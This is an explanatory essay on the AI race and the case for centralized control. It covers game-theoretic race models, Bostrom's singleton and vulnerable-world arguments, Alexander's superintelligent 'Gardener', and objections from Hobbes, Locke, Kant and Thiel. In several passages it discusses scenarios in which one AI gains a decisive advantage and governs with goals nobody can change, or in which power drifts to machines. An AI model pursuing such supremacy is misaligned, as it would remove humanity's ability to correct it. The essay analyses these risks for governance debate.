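# The danger that fear of AI competition justifies centralized control

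## Background: competition, coordination and control

Companies and states are competing to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and writers on AI governance disagree about how this competition affects safety. Some see it as the underlying cause of the danger. They argue that most developers would prefer to proceed carefully, that none can while the others hurry, and that only an authority over all of them could change that. Critics answer that the same reasoning could justify a monopoly, a single state project or a world government, any of which might be worse than the competition it replaced. The disagreement depends on elementary game theory and on a few terms that writers often conflate.

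### The trap in a small game

Suppose two developers are working on the same powerful kind of AI. Each has to choose between being careful (long tests, repairs, a late release) and being fast, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how well each developer does overall, counting profit, position and its share of any damage.

| | Developer B is careful | Developer B is fast |
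|---|---|---|
| **Developer A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Developer A is fast** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A does better by being fast in both cases, so game theorists call being fast A's dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore go fast and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Neither developer can fix this alone, because one that switches to careful while the other stays fast drops from 1 to 0. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player gains by changing course alone.

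This can happen even if neither developer is reckless or badly informed. Even if they promised each other to be careful, each would have a reason to break the promise, because breaking it would yield 5 instead of 3.

The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research organization. A multipolar trap is the same problem with any number of players. Each does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, did much to popularize the term. Only the order of the game's payoffs matters, not their size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, print almost the same table, with 4 in place of 5 and 2 in place of 1, to set out a view they then reject.

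### When the game changes

The weak point of the table is the 5, which assumes that a developer who goes fast alone comes out ahead even after counting the risk that its AI causes a disaster. Suppose the risk is serious enough to reduce the 5 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. A developer facing a careful rival now prefers to be careful (3 against 2), while a developer facing a fast rival still prefers to be fast (1 against 0). There are now two stable outcomes, one where both developers are careful and one where both are fast. The only remaining reason to go fast is doubt that the other developer will be careful. Game theorists call this a coordination game or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

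*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives an exact condition for whether a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. The countries are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still gets there first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c, since a disaster would not stop at a border. Accelerating alone therefore brings a country an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and an expected loss of c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain exceeds c and a coordination game when c exceeds the gain.

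If first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20 and x is one quarter, a government that accelerates alone gains a quarter of 80, or 20. If the two governments believe that the danger lowers each one's payoff by less than 20, both accelerate. If they believe that it lowers each payoff by more than 20, mutual restraint can hold, provided each expects restraint from the other.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives a similar threshold in a different way. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the size of the loss if control fails, and q the probability that it fails. A side that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, compared with 0 if nobody builds, so building alone stops being attractive once q is greater than W/(W + D). For someone who thinks the catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is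 10 per cent. According to the essay, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. The formula does not include the harm of losing the race, so fear of losing is a reason to race only for those who already expect the rival to race.

This corrects the simple table, but it settles less than the essay's title suggests. W and D are judgements, and nobody has measured q. One reader of the essay objected that a victor who expected to shape the whole future might value winning as highly as it dreaded catastrophe, which would raise the threshold to one half. The bad outcome also remains stable in both models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously, and finds that racing at full speed remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as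 the firms can. All three models allow a race that neither side wants, but they differ on how much it would take to stop one. In a stag hunt, the players mainly lack assurance that the others will cooperate, which is why so many proposals depend on verification, the technical or human checks that let parties to an agreement see whether the others are keeping it.

### Who is competing

The leading American AI developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Meta and Amazon also develop models. Their strongest models are mostly closed, meaning that customers pay to use them and the company keeps the trained parameters private. Several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, compete with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that when Moonshot presented Kimi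 K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. A closed model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days earlier and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days earlier. The true gap could be wider, because closed-model companies may have reached those scores sooner with unreleased models. Even so, a lead of a few months is easy to lose, so the leader has reason to hurry and its competitors can hope to catch up. Open weights also complicate any plan for control, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

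The American and Chinese governments are also involved in this competition. The United States has used export controls and investment restrictions to keep advanced technology from its rivals, and China has its own industrial and trade measures. When President Donald Trump was asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted some safety measures but said losing that lead would threaten national security.

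People in the field speak of a race for two different reasons, one of which is commercial. Whoever is first may set the standards and take the new markets, and a company that pauses alone leaves both to its competitors. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable models without stopping development. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

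The other reason is strategic and involves much larger claims. Some expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that capabilities rise far faster than before. A small lead at its start could then grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that calling the competition a "race" assumes something like this advantage, because a race has a finishing line. Nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product. If no such advantage is possible, the country that comes second can catch up, and it has much less to fear from losing. Writing in 2025, they did not think a race to AGI was under way, and they found it implausible to treat a rival as certain to race.

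Trump's remark a year later fits the racing view better than theirs, but it is evidence only of what a president believes about the prize. That belief may be enough to do harm even if the prize doesn't exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

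### Four meanings of centralized control

Competitors caught in a trap can look for someone to change the payoffs. Suppose that a body above the two developers in the small game takes 3 points from any developer that goes fast. Going fast alone now yields 2, and going fast together yields −2 each. Being careful is now the better choice whatever the other developer does, so neither has to trust the other. Such a body is a central authority, meaning that it can make binding decisions for all competitors and enforce them without their continued consent. An agreement that any member may leave at will is not a central authority.

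In debates about AI, "centralized control" can mean at least four arrangements, and an argument for or against one may have little bearing on the others.

The first is one dominant company. Its competitors have failed, been bought or fallen too far behind to compete, so it decides how fast the technology develops, who may use it and on what terms. No one has to appoint it to this role, but it would still be subject to the law of the country where it operates, as long as the government there can enforce it.

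In a national project, the government takes charge by merging the leading developers, taking them over or building a programme of its own. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the United States to win the race rather than end it. Such a project removes rivalry among domestic companies, but if two countries each have one, their governments are in the same position as developers A and B in the table.

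An international body with enforcement powers would have authority over governments as well. Abraham and colleagues describe proposals for a global consortium, modelled on Cold War arms control, that would have real-time access to the newest models and could penalize violators. How much such a body would centralize control depends on details that its supporters sometimes leave open, above all whether a powerful state could refuse an inspection or withdraw.

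In the last arrangement, a single AI governs. It makes and enforces decisions itself, rather than only helping people administer theirs. Its builders may have chosen its goals, but they and everyone else might be unable to change them afterwards.

Any of these could develop into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. The definition deliberately leaves open who rules and how, and *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine as possible examples. A dominant company that a court can break up is not a singleton, nor is a national project with an equally powerful foreign rival.

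### Central authority and concentration of power

Power is concentrated when a few people can decide for many and cannot easily be checked or removed, whether or not anyone planned it. Concentration of power differs from a central authority, which is an institution with certain legal or practical powers, because it describes how power is actually distributed.

Power can become concentrated without a central authority. If five fiercely competing companies ran the systems on which most work and communication depend, and each was led by a founder whom neither shareholders nor governments could dismiss, five people would decide for billions even though no central body gave them orders. A state that used a decisive strategic advantage to subdue its rivals would reach the same condition by force, and would probably set up a central authority only afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list a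 slower route among their catastrophic risks, in which competition pushes people to rely on AI a little more each year until institutions no longer respond to human beings and power has passed to machines without anyone ordering it.

A central authority could conceivably control one activity and hold little power over anything else. For example, an inspectorate might have only the power to halt the training of AI models above a certain size, with directors who serve fixed terms and courts that can overrule them. People disagree about whether these limits would survive in practice, and much of the case against centralization depends on whether they would.

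The most extreme fear about centralized control is value lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. Those who fear it most tend towards pluralism, the view that power over AI should stay divided among many independent holders. *The polarity problem*, for instance, suggests that worlds with several powerful AI systems tend to be safer than worlds with one. Pluralists can still support rules, and many favour polycentric governance, in which many overlapping and partly independent bodies make the rules and no single body is in command.

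Some people fear that AI developers who cannot trust one another will neglect safety as they compete, until somebody builds an AI that nobody can control. Others fear the central authority that would be set up to end this competition, because a body strong enough to restrain every developer may also be strong enough to rule everyone else, with no rival left to correct it. Many people hold both fears and disagree mainly about which danger is more likely and which could still be undone.

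## The argument from competition to a single authority

The case for a single authority is older than the present competition in AI. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that unrestrained competition could gradually eliminate everything people value, and that only a singleton could prevent it. Ten years later Alexander made a similar argument in the essay that popularized the multipolar trap. In 2019 Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, added the danger that a single invention could bring civilization down. Together these texts yield an argument with four premises:

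1. Competitors who sacrifice other values for advantage displace those who do not.
2. Better technology removes the limits that kept this tolerable, or lets one actor destroy everyone.
3. Only an agency above all competitors can stop it.
4. Such an agency can be made good enough to be better than the trap.

Conclusion: humanity should build one.

Neither writer states the argument in quite this form. Alexander comes closest to asserting all of it. Bostrom argues for premises 1 to 3, mostly in conditional terms, but leaves premise 4 open and never draws the conclusion.

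### How competition eliminates values

In the game of the two developers, each player makes a choice and regrets the result. Premise 1 is a stronger claim because it covers people who refuse to play. Alexander illustrates it with rats on an island. The first arrivals find so much food that they have time to make art. They breed until the island can feed no more of them, and then a group that gives up art to search for food loses fewer members than the others. After some generations no rat makes art, and any group that revives it dies out. A group that limited its births to prevent overcrowding would also disappear, outnumbered by the offspring of groups that did not.

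Employers, armies and governments can find themselves in the rats' position. A factory owner who wants to pay higher wages would lose business to cheaper rivals. Alexander argues that in each case someone gains an advantage by giving up something else of value. The others copy the move or drop out, and everyone ends up roughly where they started, but without what was given up. In ten of his 14 examples, competition is so intense that those who hold out do not survive. Premise 1 describes only this kind of competition. In the other four, which include scientific publishing and government subsidies to companies, those who hold out survive, and the result is chronic waste.

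Bostrom takes the process to its limit by supposing that people can copy their minds into computers (mind uploading) and that these copies can buy mental skills from one another. A copy that buys its arithmetic, its language and eventually its decision-making from specialists works more efficiently than one that does all its own thinking. If the most efficient arrangement doesn't need complete human-like minds, they lose out, and consciousness may disappear with them. The result could be an immensely rich and inventive society with nobody to enjoy it. In a milder scenario the workers remain conscious, but those who do nothing but drudgery outcompete those who make time for friendship, play or art.

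If people who keep the old way of life lose this competition, they might still survive in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom counts that as a disaster too, because the winners would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

He does not predict either outcome. He disputes the belief that evolution will keep producing valuable things because it has already produced minds and culture. He thinks the record so far is weak evidence for this belief, because even if life died out on 99.9 per cent of planets before intelligent observers evolved, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken history of success.

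### What better technology changes

Premise 1 alone implies that art and leisure should have vanished long ago, but Alexander names four restraints that have prevented this. People have had spare resources. Human bodies limit how hard anyone can work and how fast a population can grow. Companies and politicians have had to satisfy customers, workers and voters to win. Laws, customs and institutions have let people coordinate.

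Premise 2 is that technology weakens these restraints. A coffee grower in Ethiopia cannot cut wages too far, because his workers would leave, and cannot let quality drop too far, because buyers would go elsewhere. If robots pick the coffee, the grower no longer has to keep workers content. He also doesn't have to protect buyers' health if his pesticide makes them ill without their knowing the cause.

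The limits on population growth could also disappear. Bostrom points out that average income has risen only because the economy has grown faster than the population, and that this depends on people wanting few children and taking years to raise them. An uploaded mind could copy itself almost instantly, and the population of such minds might double within days. No economy could keep up, so average income would fall until it barely covered the cost of existing.

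Coordination is the restraint that technology might strengthen. Alexander grants that the internet helps people organize but doubts this will be enough. He also thinks no human coalition could restrain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, because the superintelligence would hold most of the power.

The other half of premise 2 concerns sudden destruction. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

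Nuclear weapons illustrate what Bostrom means by luck. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would then have had to tell his colleagues the secret to persuade them to keep silent. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but other scientists would have made the same discovery and some people would have hidden the materials. Only a tiny fraction of humanity would want to blow up a city, but that would still be hundreds of people, and each could act alone.

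The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it states that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept individuals reliably enough to stop every act that almost everyone condemns.
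- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments pursue their own interests, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

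Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could cause such an event.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make from common materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Nuclear arsenals so exposed that whoever strikes first is safe |
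| 2b | A great many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times more severe than the real kind |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Bostrom places a race to build superintelligence under Type 2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take greater risks. He illustrates the same dilemma with a variation on the Manhattan Project, whose scientists calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. He imagines that they had instead found a 1 per cent chance that it would, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have tested the atomic bomb anyway for fear that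 Hitler would get one first.

AI could also create a Type 1 vulnerability. If an open-weight model let anyone design a pandemic pathogen, the danger would come from its users and would remain even if the developers stopped racing.

### Why smaller remedies might fail

Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 may still hope for a remedy short of a singleton. Bostrom considers and rejects preventing ruthlessly efficient kinds of mind from arising. He argues that learning and new combinations of skills would keep producing them unless society banned all experiment, and that some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure for an advantage. The remaining option is to change incentives, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidizing fuller kinds of life.

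He doubts that a free market would achieve this on its own. The more efficient minds might rob the others, or influence governments to write laws in their favour. Even if property were secure, people's values could drift over generations. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people might all want the old way of life to survive, but each would know that one contribution makes almost no difference and would spend the money on something else.

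A government could impose the necessary taxes, but governments also compete. A country that taxes its most productive activities falls behind one that does not, so the same selection operates between countries. A government that foresees this may abandon the policy before any rival overtakes it. Alexander illustrates the point with a walled garden, a society that bans dangerous research and subordinates business to human interests. That society still has to face the armies, diseases and products of outsiders who do neither. Both writers conclude that the problem keeps recurring at higher levels until there is an authority with no outside competitors. This conclusion is the main support for premise 3.

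Bostrom also considers a case in which advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Those who cared about more than efficiency might then bargain for protection from the winning side in a war. He thinks this would be a wasteful and risky way to reach a singleton, because the victorious alliance would in effect be one.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom reaches a similar position by ruling out the alternatives. He considers halting invention everywhere unrealistic, and thinks the permanent stagnation that would follow would itself be a catastrophe. He thinks it sensible to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up defences against them, but this does not help where adequate defences are much harder to develop than the weapon. Changing people's motives would do little about Type 1. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might reduce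 that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether causing devastation with a new weapon would take thousands of such people or just one. He therefore turns to preventive policing within states and global governance.

To show how far preventive policing might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places that have adequate sensors. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom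 calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

Bostrom's other remedy is global governance, by which he means the ability to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to refuse. To deal with vulnerable nuclear arsenals, a global institution could order every state to disarm and then inspect each one as intrusively as necessary. It might also keep its own nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rearm. Bostrom does not assume that states would consent to such an institution. For his hypothesis, he writes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

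The two remedies address different dangers. Watching private citizens does not stop states or companies from racing to build AI. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. His reasoning about an AI race therefore supports global governance but gives little support to the freedom tag. Universal surveillance becomes relevant if AI gives individuals the means of mass destruction, and even then a world body might be needed to deal with states that refused to watch their citizens. Critics sometimes miss these conditions. A reader's comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of the paper, objects that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology appears.

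Bostrom argues that waiting for such a technology to appear could be a mistake. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. After a biological discovery that anyone could misuse, there might be only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take many years to build. One option would be to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch the rest on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system operates, but says that whether this would work in practice needs further study.

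### Whether the authority could be good

Premise 4 is easier to believe if the authority need not resemble a dictatorship, and Bostrom's concept of a singleton was broad from the start. In a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) wrote that a singleton need not have a single mind and could contain many independent ones. In a later note, he described it as having effective control over major features of its territory, such as taxation. According to Bostrom, elected representatives could decide its goals, as in a liberal democracy. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might only guarantee security and a few other background conditions, so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it.

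These examples show that a good singleton is conceivable, but they give little evidence of how likely one is. Bostrom has reservations about what happens if a singleton turns out badly. When one state adopts a ruinous system today, other states may overtake it or intervene, and its people can emigrate or learn from more successful neighbours. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so none of these corrections would work. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve different societies within itself to reduce this danger, but that safeguard depends on the singleton already being good. With sufficiently advanced surveillance and mind control, a singleton might also last for ever.

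Creating a singleton could be dangerous too, especially if one country tried to do it by force while others were still strong enough to resist. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent one could also require sacrifices and carry risks in some situations. He thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, but he was predicting this, not recommending it. He ends *The Future of Human Evolution* by warning that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime, and by treating what to do now as a separate question.

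In his 2019 paper, Bostrom says his argument gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that this reason carries more weight the more probable his hypothesis is. He does not judge whether the reasons in favor outweigh those against. The risks he lists include despots becoming safe from rebellion, people being afraid to voice unpopular opinions, and a world government adopting a pernicious ideology and permitting no experiment that might reveal a better way. He says almost nothing about how to weigh these risks because he considers them well known. This left the paper open to use as an example of the thinking it describes, and the investor Peter Thiel has since cited it in warnings about a world state.

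Alexander goes further, but he too begins with a human ruler and sees the danger. He suggests that a monarch stands outside the competition that traps everyone else and can therefore change their incentives without being subject to any. But everyone then depends on one person's whims, and Alexander names Stalin as the risk. He describes the choice between tyranny and a failure to coordinate as a trade-off and admits that it is a really hard problem.

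His monarch also does not meet the requirement in premise 3. Readers of the essay pointed out that dictators depend on generals and officials and have to keep competing to avoid being overthrown. A monarch's country also has foreign rivals, which is the same weakness the walled garden has.

Alexander looks to superintelligence for a ruler without these weaknesses. He expects an intelligence explosion to put one AI so far ahead that it could permanently suppress all competition. He thinks humanity would be doomed if several competing parties reached that point together. His remaining hope is that the winning AI shares human values. It could then serve as a "Gardener" over the entire universe and protect art, love and everything else that competition would destroy. He believes something will soon hold supreme power in any case, so he considers trying to choose what it is less arrogant than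 not trying.

The problem of Stalin remains, but the outcome now depends on whether the builders can give an AI the right values, and on whose values they choose, rather than on a ruler's character. Alexander does not say who would decide this or what anyone could do if they chose wrongly. His case also depends on the intelligence explosion being fast enough to leave a single winner. If several AIs stayed roughly level, none could act as the Gardener. Since writing the essay, Alexander has supported an agreement between the United States and China on AI, which would leave both governments in place, so he does not favor centralization in every case.

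### Which premises the critics attack

Some critics dispute premise 1. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* accepts that many problems arise from how people respond to incentives, but holds that people can make progress if they try hard enough. Scientists, for example, have organized against poor statistical methods even though lax methods could help an individual career. Such cases show that people who sacrifice a value for advantage do not always win. They are weaker evidence about races in which a few months' lead might be decisive. The more serious disputes remain even if premise 1 is fully granted.

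Premise 2 is a forecast, and critics can reject either half of it. Technology may create new resources and better defences as fast as it removes old restraints, and a lead in AI may never become large enough to threaten everyone. The evidence for the premise comes mostly from thought experiments about uploaded minds and easily made bombs, which show that a technology could have such effects but not that AI will.

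The meaning of premise 3 depends on how broadly one defines a singleton. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a shared moral code that people enforce on one another, as possible singletons because both could solve global coordination problems. If anything with that ability counts, it is true almost by definition that only a singleton can solve such problems, and the premise gives no reason to prefer a world government to a well-enforced treaty. If the premise means that only a central authority can solve them, it is a substantial claim about institutions, which critics who favour treaties or polycentric governance deny. An argument equivocates if it uses the broad sense to establish premise 3 and then recommends a central authority.

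The objection about tyranny applies to premise 4. Under that premise, a good authority *can* be made, but the conclusion requires that an actual attempt would probably produce one. Premise 1 makes that harder to believe. If competitors win by sacrificing other values for advantage, then whoever gets far enough ahead to found a singleton is likely to have sacrificed a good deal already. Supporters could reply that all the competitors might set up the authority together before anyone wins. But competitors who could agree on that would already have overcome much of the distrust that was supposed to make a single authority necessary.

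## The objection that this reasoning licenses tyranny

Critics who say that the case for a single authority could lead to tyranny may be making any of four objections. The first is that a ruler would not end the competition, because officials and heirs would continue it inside the regime. The second is that a ruler would end the competition but do more harm than the competition had. The third is less about the ruler than about the warnings of catastrophe, which anyone who wants power can use as an excuse. The fourth is that a developer or state seeking supremacy would frighten its rivals into racing harder or attacking first.

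Answering one of these objections can make another worse. Rival factions within a regime still compete, but they may at least restrain the ruler. Removing the factions would end that competition and leave nobody inside the regime able to restrain the ruler.

### Competition inside the regime

Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for a single ruler in *Leviathan* (1651), after nearly a decade of civil war in England. He argued that people with no common power over them will fight even if most would rather not, because they want the same things, care about their reputations, and cannot trust one another. Even a person content with little has reason to attack a neighbour who may be planning an attack. Hobbes's remedy is a covenant in which everyone agrees with everyone else to obey a sovereign, either one person or an assembly. The sovereign promises nothing in return, so subjects can never accuse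 it of breaking the agreement.

But no sovereign can govern alone. Ministers compete for favour, generals for budgets and relatives for the succession. If premise 1 is true and competition rewards those who sacrifice other values for advantage, it should reward ruthless courtiers as well as ruthless companies. When Lenin died in 1924, the Soviet Union had only one legal party, but Stalin still had to defeat several rivals to lead it. He did so largely through his control of party appointments.

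The same could happen inside a national AI project. Suppose a government merges developers A and B into one programme, with each as a separate laboratory. Whichever laboratory delivers results first gets more computing power, and its director gets a promotion. The directors then face the same payoffs as the developers did, with careers in place of profits. A minister could punish haste only after finding out about it, and both directors have reason to hide it.

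Soviet nuclear power shows that removing competitors does not by itself make people careful. The state's reactor designers had no commercial rivals. They knew from a 1983 test at the Ignalina plant that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power. Nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl, which used the same type of reactor, and in April 1986 they pressed the shutdown button moments before their reactor exploded. One accident proves no general rule about monopolies, but in this case secrecy was enough to defeat safety even without competition.

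Hobbes acknowledged the problem of courtiers but replied that an assembly has more favourites to satisfy than a monarch. He added that a monarch cannot quarrel with himself, and that the ruler should settle the succession by naming an heir. But an ambitious general could still ignore the ruler's choice.

The reasoning is easier to defend without the claim that a ruler ends competition. Companies under one legal system still try to ruin each other, but they mostly use prices and lawsuits rather than arson because they are subject to courts and police. An AI authority might likewise do enough good by banning only one dangerous practice, such as training very large models without safety tests, and leaving all other competition alone. The objection is therefore fairly weak against an inspectorate with such limited powers.

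Alexander's Gardener has to suppress every kind of competition. As an AI, it would have no generals or heirs, but an AI governing a planet would probably run as many copies, and nobody has shown that the copies would stay united.

### Polecats, foxes and lions

John Locke agreed that people need a government to protect them from one another, but in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) he denied that this gives them a reason to accept an absolute one. In section 93, he mocks people who take care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes, "but are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". The polecats and foxes stand for one's fellow subjects, and the lions for the monarch. Locke was writing mainly against the royalist Robert Filmer, but the passage works equally well as a reply to Hobbes.

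Locke argued that people leave the state of nature by accepting a common judge for their disputes. An absolute ruler accepts no judge, so he remains in the state of nature towards his subjects, and he has an army. In section 137 Locke adds that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than a person exposed to 100,000 separate men. Nobody can be sure that the commander has better intentions than anyone else, and he has 100,000 times the force.

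Hobbes had already answered this kind of complaint by arguing that no human arrangement is free of drawbacks, and that the worst a government does to its people in general hardly compares with the miseries of civil war. That comparison was easier to believe in 1651 than it is now, because the governments of Stalin and Mao each caused the deaths of millions of their own subjects in peacetime.

Hobbes did not, however, conclude that the world needs a single sovereign. He observed that kings face one another like gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on each other. He thought this rivalry was bearable because it protects the industry of their subjects, who therefore escape the misery of people with no ruler. Anyone who wants to extend his argument to the whole world has to show that rivalry between states has become as ruinous as rivalry between individuals. People who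 expect an AI race to end in catastrophe believe that it has, but they need evidence about AI to establish it.

In "Perpetual Peace" (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred many separate states, even with the risk of war between them, to one power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism, destroy the seeds of goodness, and then collapse into anarchy. On this view, a universal state would oppress people and still fail to end conflict. Kant's alternative was a league of free states that keep their independence and renounce war with one another. It is less clear how far he opposed a world state, because the same essay allows that reason would favour a world republic if states were willing to join one.

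Defenders of a central authority can use Locke's argument themselves. He objected to absolute power, and his remedy was a government bound by known laws, with impartial judges and a people entitled to resist it. A world body with those limits would not be the absolute ruler he feared. Locke also thought it foolish to seek protection from other people by submitting to such a ruler, but the danger from other people may have grown. If any one person can kill everybody, as in Bostrom's story of the easily made bomb, it is no longer foolish to accept some risk of tyranny to remove that danger.

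However, Locke's safeguard may not work at that scale. He relied on the people to overthrow a government that betrayed them, but the subjects of a world government with automated police and soldiers might be unable to. Kant expected despotism to collapse under its own size, but modern communications have made that less likely. So besides a charter with the right limits, the defenders need a way to enforce those limits against the body that holds most of the force.

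### Catastrophe as a pretext

Dishonest people can exploit a sincere warning. If the public comes to believe that AI could kill everyone, a politician can ask for powers that nobody would grant in calmer times. The researcher who gave the warning will have no say in how the politician uses those powers.

The best-known current version of this worry comes from Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the surveillance and data-analysis company Palantir. In autumn 2025, he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the false saviour in Christian prophecy who rules the world shortly before its end. He had already made the main argument publicly in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024.

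Thiel began with a gap in two stories from the early 1900s, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man becomes ruler of the world, but neither author explains convincingly why everyone submits. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the explanation, because people will submit if they are frightened enough. In his account, the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety.

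Thiel compared this with *One World or None*, a 1946 film that called for worldwide control of atomic energy. Since nobody wants no world, the title leaves one world as the only answer. He would rather ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?", because both options are plainly bad and the question makes people look for a third. He also said that because hardly anyone worries about the world state, people should worry about it more than about Armageddon.

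Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes Thiel as saying that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who he said argue for world government: Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. He also predicted that the Antichrist would ride Hobbes's Leviathan to world power, and he listed tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of the system that already exist.

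Thiel's description fits the people he named rather badly. Yudkowsky has called for an international halt to advanced AI, which is much narrower than stopping all science. Bostrom left open whether the world should adopt stronger global governance. Thiel also told the Hoover Institution that Bostrom's solution includes forcing people not to hold overly diverse views, but Bostrom expected little from changing people's motives.

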